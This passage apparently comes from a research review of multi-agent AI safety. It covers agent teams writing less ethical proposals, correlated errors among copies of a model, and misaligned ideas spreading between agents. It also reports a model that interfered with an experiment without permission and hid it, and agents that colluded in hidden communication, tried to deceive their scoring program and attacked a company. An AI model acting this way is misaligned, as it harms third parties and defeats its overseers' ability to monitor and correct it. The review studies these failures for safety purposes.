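Coordination can also protect people. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI agents grow hops or barley, trade to make beer, and either give the beer to humans or use it to expand their own farms. With equal output, an agent that keeps all its beer is twice as likely to take over a vacant farm as one that gives half away. Agents with a simple rule to share soon lost out to selfish ones. Sharing lasted longer when agents also refused to trade with partners that did not share, and longest when they did both only while they formed a large enough majority. Agents can refuse to trade with selfish partners only if they can see one another's principles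 beforehand.

### An organisation of agents against one agent

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of language-model agents with the same model working alone. Ten of the 12 tasks were requests to a consultancy for a business proposal, each based on a real enforcement action by US federal authorities. In one, a bank wanted more profit from its loans, and its most profitable customers were often poorer households and minority communities that kept refinancing. The other two tasks were to build software: a news recommender that could gain views by promoting misinformation, and a hospital treatment policy that could save money by missing cases of sepsis.

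In the consultancies, agents with different roles exchanged emails and one of them wrote the proposal. In the software teams, a manager divided the work among coders, who approved one another's changes. The lone agent received the whole task. For the proposals, it was also told to imagine a discussion among the consultancy's members.

Language models graded each proposal for business value and ethics. The ethics rubric was adapted from the constitution Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. For the software, the researchers measured results directly, such as the share of sepsis cases missed. They converted all scores to a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the organisation's average score minus the lone agent's, for two Claude models.

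| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommender | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

With Opus 4.1, organisations did better on business and worse on ethics than lone agents in all three settings. Lone agents refused more of the consultancy requests, but this accounts for only about a fifth of the ethics gap there. On the original seven-point scale, the gap was 2.92 points with refusals included and 2.27 without them. Human raters who did not know which system had written each proposal also scored lone agents higher on ethics, with an average of 0.72 against 0.38 for organisations across 74 proposals.

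The gain in business value is harder to interpret, because proposals lost marks under the rubric if they replaced the client's problem with a more ethical one. A lone agent refused to help the bank target vulnerable borrowers and proposed fairer loans instead. It scored 7 out of 7 for ethics and 2 for business. An organisation proposed seeking out customers in low-income areas, and scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

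The gap also depends on the model. With Opus 4.5 it nearly disappeared in two settings but stayed the same size in the news task. Sonnet 4 also showed a large gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a team, and GPT-5-mini's teams often failed because agents did not send their emails correctly. The results show that such a gap can occur, but they are weak evidence about current teams because all five models date from 2025.

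### Teamwork or divided information?

Shen and colleagues suggest two causes. When a manager splits a task, each agent sees a narrower problem and may never consider the ethical limits that apply to the whole. Agents may also ignore teammates that object. In the consultancies, agents stopped emailing colleagues who had refused to take part and continued working with the others.

The news task illustrates the first cause. One agent documented the aim of limiting misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked the most suspect articles highest. Shen and colleagues report that neither agent could see the other's work. Misinformation filled 88% of the team's top 50 recommendations, compared with 20% for the lone agent, and the team's list drew 4.1 million views against 2.7 million. Miscoordination made the team's results better for its business goal and worse for the public, the reverse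 of the shortcut example.

The bank's consultancy is closer to that example. Its agents worked together well enough to produce a detailed plan, and leaving out the objectors helped them finish it. Cemri and colleagues listed ignoring another agent's input as a type of failure, but here the result counted as a success under the business score.

The experiment does not separate the effect of teamwork from the effect of dividing information, because the lone agent saw the whole problem while the team's members often saw only parts of it. The two arrangements also differed in how much the agents wrote and how they exchanged work. A cleaner test would add a single agent that did each subtask in a separate session and saw only that subtask's instructions. If its ethics score fell as far as the team's, divided information would be enough to explain the gap. Another test could give every team member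 the full brief. If the gap remained, the agents' interactions would be a more likely cause.

### Copies of one model

Copies of a model can coordinate more easily because they tend to interpret unclear messages and choose conventions in the same way, but they also tend to make the same mistakes. If each reviewer misses one fault in ten, three independent reviewers would all miss only one in a thousand, while three that always miss the same faults would still let through one in ten. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls this problem monoculture collapse and warns that the agents' agreement can make a wrong answer look reliable.

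If the errors of *N* agents have an average correlation ρ, their combined judgement is worth about as much as that of

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent agents. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model on forecasting questions, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. As *N* grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so even a thousand copies would be worth less than 1.5. A market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than one agent alone (70.2%).

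Mixing models helps, but the correlation between different models was still 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that models from different companies choose the same wrong answer more often than would happen by chance. In simulated financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weaker models from the same company. Buying from several companies may therefore add little independence, and a developer would need to measure how often the particular models fail together.

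Copies of a model can share bad dispositions as well as errors. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) placed single agents in a simulated AI laboratory that was about to run an experiment the agent had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In 220 runs with 11 other models, hidden interference occurred only once. A company that used many copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro in such a situation could therefore expect many of them to interfere, even if they never exchanged a message. But the researchers had searched for scenarios that produced failures, partly by testing them on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they warn against using the rates to rank models. Gemini 3.1 Pro also mentioned in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test.

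### How misaligned behaviour spreads

Agents can also influence one another directly. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead agents to spread them. In one experiment, six agents worked on the same coding project, and the researchers instructed one to spread a belief to the others. The beliefs ranged from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI over people. The researchers counted another agent as infected only if its final notes clearly promoted the belief.

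Harmful beliefs generally spread less well than harmless ones. Some Gemini 3 Flash agents adopted a belief in AI supremacy and abandoned their work, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 resisted it. In a second experiment, agents met in pairs and kept only their files between sessions. GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as Claude Haiku 4.5 with messages requesting a particular action, so more capable models were not always more resistant.

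The second experiment also gives a rough condition for wider spread. If an infected agent meets *k* others and passes the idea on with probability *p* each time, it causes *kp* new infections on average, so the idea spreads when *kp* is above 1. Agents passed the message on in 55% of meetings if they had saved it in the file containing their basic instructions, and in 17% if they had saved it elsewhere. The idea would therefore spread if agents in the first group had at least two meetings each, or if those in the second had at least six.

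A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune to them, even when the researchers tried to design messages to overcome it. Warned agents sometimes persuaded infected partners to remove the idea from their files. Agents were also less receptive when they had a task or believed that a message came from a social network. On a real social network for AI agents, the researchers found attempts to spread such ideas but no sign that they were very successful. They call the risk "real but currently limited". Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, cites the study as finding that the risk is currently easy to mitigate, but adds that realistic spread may be hard to simulate.

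A warning works best when agents can recognise the message they should reject. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) found that agents in repeated three-player games drifted towards antisocial behaviour as they reacted to one another. Repeating their original instructions often made the drift worse, while reinforcing the model's existing traits reduced it.

Misaligned goals can also pass from one session to the next. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) found this in every model tested, and in 164 of 200 combinations of model and scenario. It happened even when the first agent's instructions described only misaligned values and stated no goal. In those tests, agents took misaligned actions in 18% of runs overall, ranging from 4% to 62% across models. The study concludes that auditing or disabling the agents' memory is not enough to prevent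 it. Warnings still succeeded against mind viruses, but these results show that one easy defence may not stop every way misaligned goals spread.

A group can also get stuck on a position without anyone trying to spread it. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly showed an agent the opinions of all the others in its group and asked which of two positions it supported. If *m* runs from −1, when everyone supports B, to 1, when everyone supports A, the chance that the agent chose A closely followed

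½ [1 + tanh(β(*m* + *h*))],

where β measures how strongly agents follow the majority and *h* how far they lean towards A. With β = 2 and *h* = 0.1, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses A about 60% of the time. If 90% of the group already supports B, so that *m* = −0.8, it chooses A only about 6% of the time. The group then stays with B although every member leans towards A.

This resembles the lesser equilibrium of the lifting game, except that the agents have no reward to maximise. The "misalignment" in the title means that a group holds the opposite opinion to the one it would reach from an even start, which need not lead to harmful acts. Temporary agents that never changed their opinion could also tip a group permanently. In De Marzo and colleagues' example, tipping 50 ordinary agents took 35 of these temporary ones, a large number for an attacker to add unnoticed.

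### What the incidents add

Anderson reviewed three incidents outside such experiments. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used a team of Claude agents for espionage. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code during a security test, and that copies of the model had coordinated across separate test runs. In the largest incident, in July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during tests of the agents' hacking ability.

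*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the messages and reasoning behind the July attack. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended and wanted to learn how to deceive the program that would score them. The agents developed shared rules for claiming jobs and telling others to stop, though these sometimes broke down into conflict. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

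These risks are surprising because OpenAI gave each agent its own task, and helping the others could reduce an agent's own chance of success. OpenAI believes that the habit of unauthorised communication began to develop as a side effect of training agents to work together through an official channel. It also found that training had rewarded some improvised collaboration. Anderson suggests that learning to serve as a subagent, a helper directed by another agent, may have made the agents more willing to put a group's goal before their own task. Anderson adds that this explanation would be less worrying than if the agents had learned to seek allies as a general strategy.

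This explanation is uncertain. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, and nobody has published a comparison with a similar model that lacked the subagent training. The agents' stated reasons are useful evidence about what they were trying to do, but we cannot tell from those reasons how the agents would have behaved without messages from others. Agents usually found the message board while already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have attracted misbehaving agents as well as influenced them.

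The incident also doesn't show how often agents misbehave in general. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in. But OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and the investigators' main data came from those that had used the board. If there were 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers would be 3.5% of the total. Even that figure would apply only to these tests, in which OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold in the same kind of test.

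Published incidents are a selected sample, since companies must notice them and then choose to disclose them. They can show that a failure is possible and how it unfolded, which laboratory studies often cannot. Anderson advises monitoring a model with a different one, preferably from another family. This is sensible given the correlated errors described above, but the evidence on mixed providers suggests that a model from another provider may still share too many of its errors.

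### Which findings apply to teams of AI agents

Unclear credit is as much a problem for investigators as for learning algorithms. In the shortcut example, either agent could have prevented the principal's whole loss by working properly. In the Hugging Face incident, assignments passed from agent to agent, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to one coordinator. Replacing or correcting a single agent may therefore do little, even if that agent played a large part. Anderson warns that agents rewarded for their apparent contributions may learn to claim credit falsely or hide their work from one another.

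Research on incompatible conventions applies most directly to agents from different developers, which may read the same signal differently. It also applies to oversight, because a person or program monitoring a team's messages is like a new partner in Hanabi who sees every hint but doesn't know the code. Anderson notes that training agents to communicate briefly may make their messages harder to interpret. Testing agents with unfamiliar partners could help reveal a private code, but agents that coordinate well with strangers can still pursue a harmful goal.

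Dispersed information is a problem however the agents learned their behaviour. In Shen and colleagues' news team, no single agent had to see both the stated aim and the code that defeated it, so a monitor that checks each agent separately can miss the contradiction. Sharing more information would help here, but it isn't always safe. Pynadath and Tambe proved that free communication cannot lower a team's own reward, but their proof doesn't cover harm to others. In the shortcut example, a message that raised the team's reward would harm the principal.

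Of the theory's assumptions, the absence of conflict is the one developers can least take for granted. Giving agents the same instruction does not give them the same reward, and how an owner scores its agents does not reliably predict whether they will cooperate. OpenAI's agents had separate tasks, yet some sacrificed their own chances for the group. In Anthropic's August 2026 study, copies of one model sabotaged one another because their instructions were incompatible.
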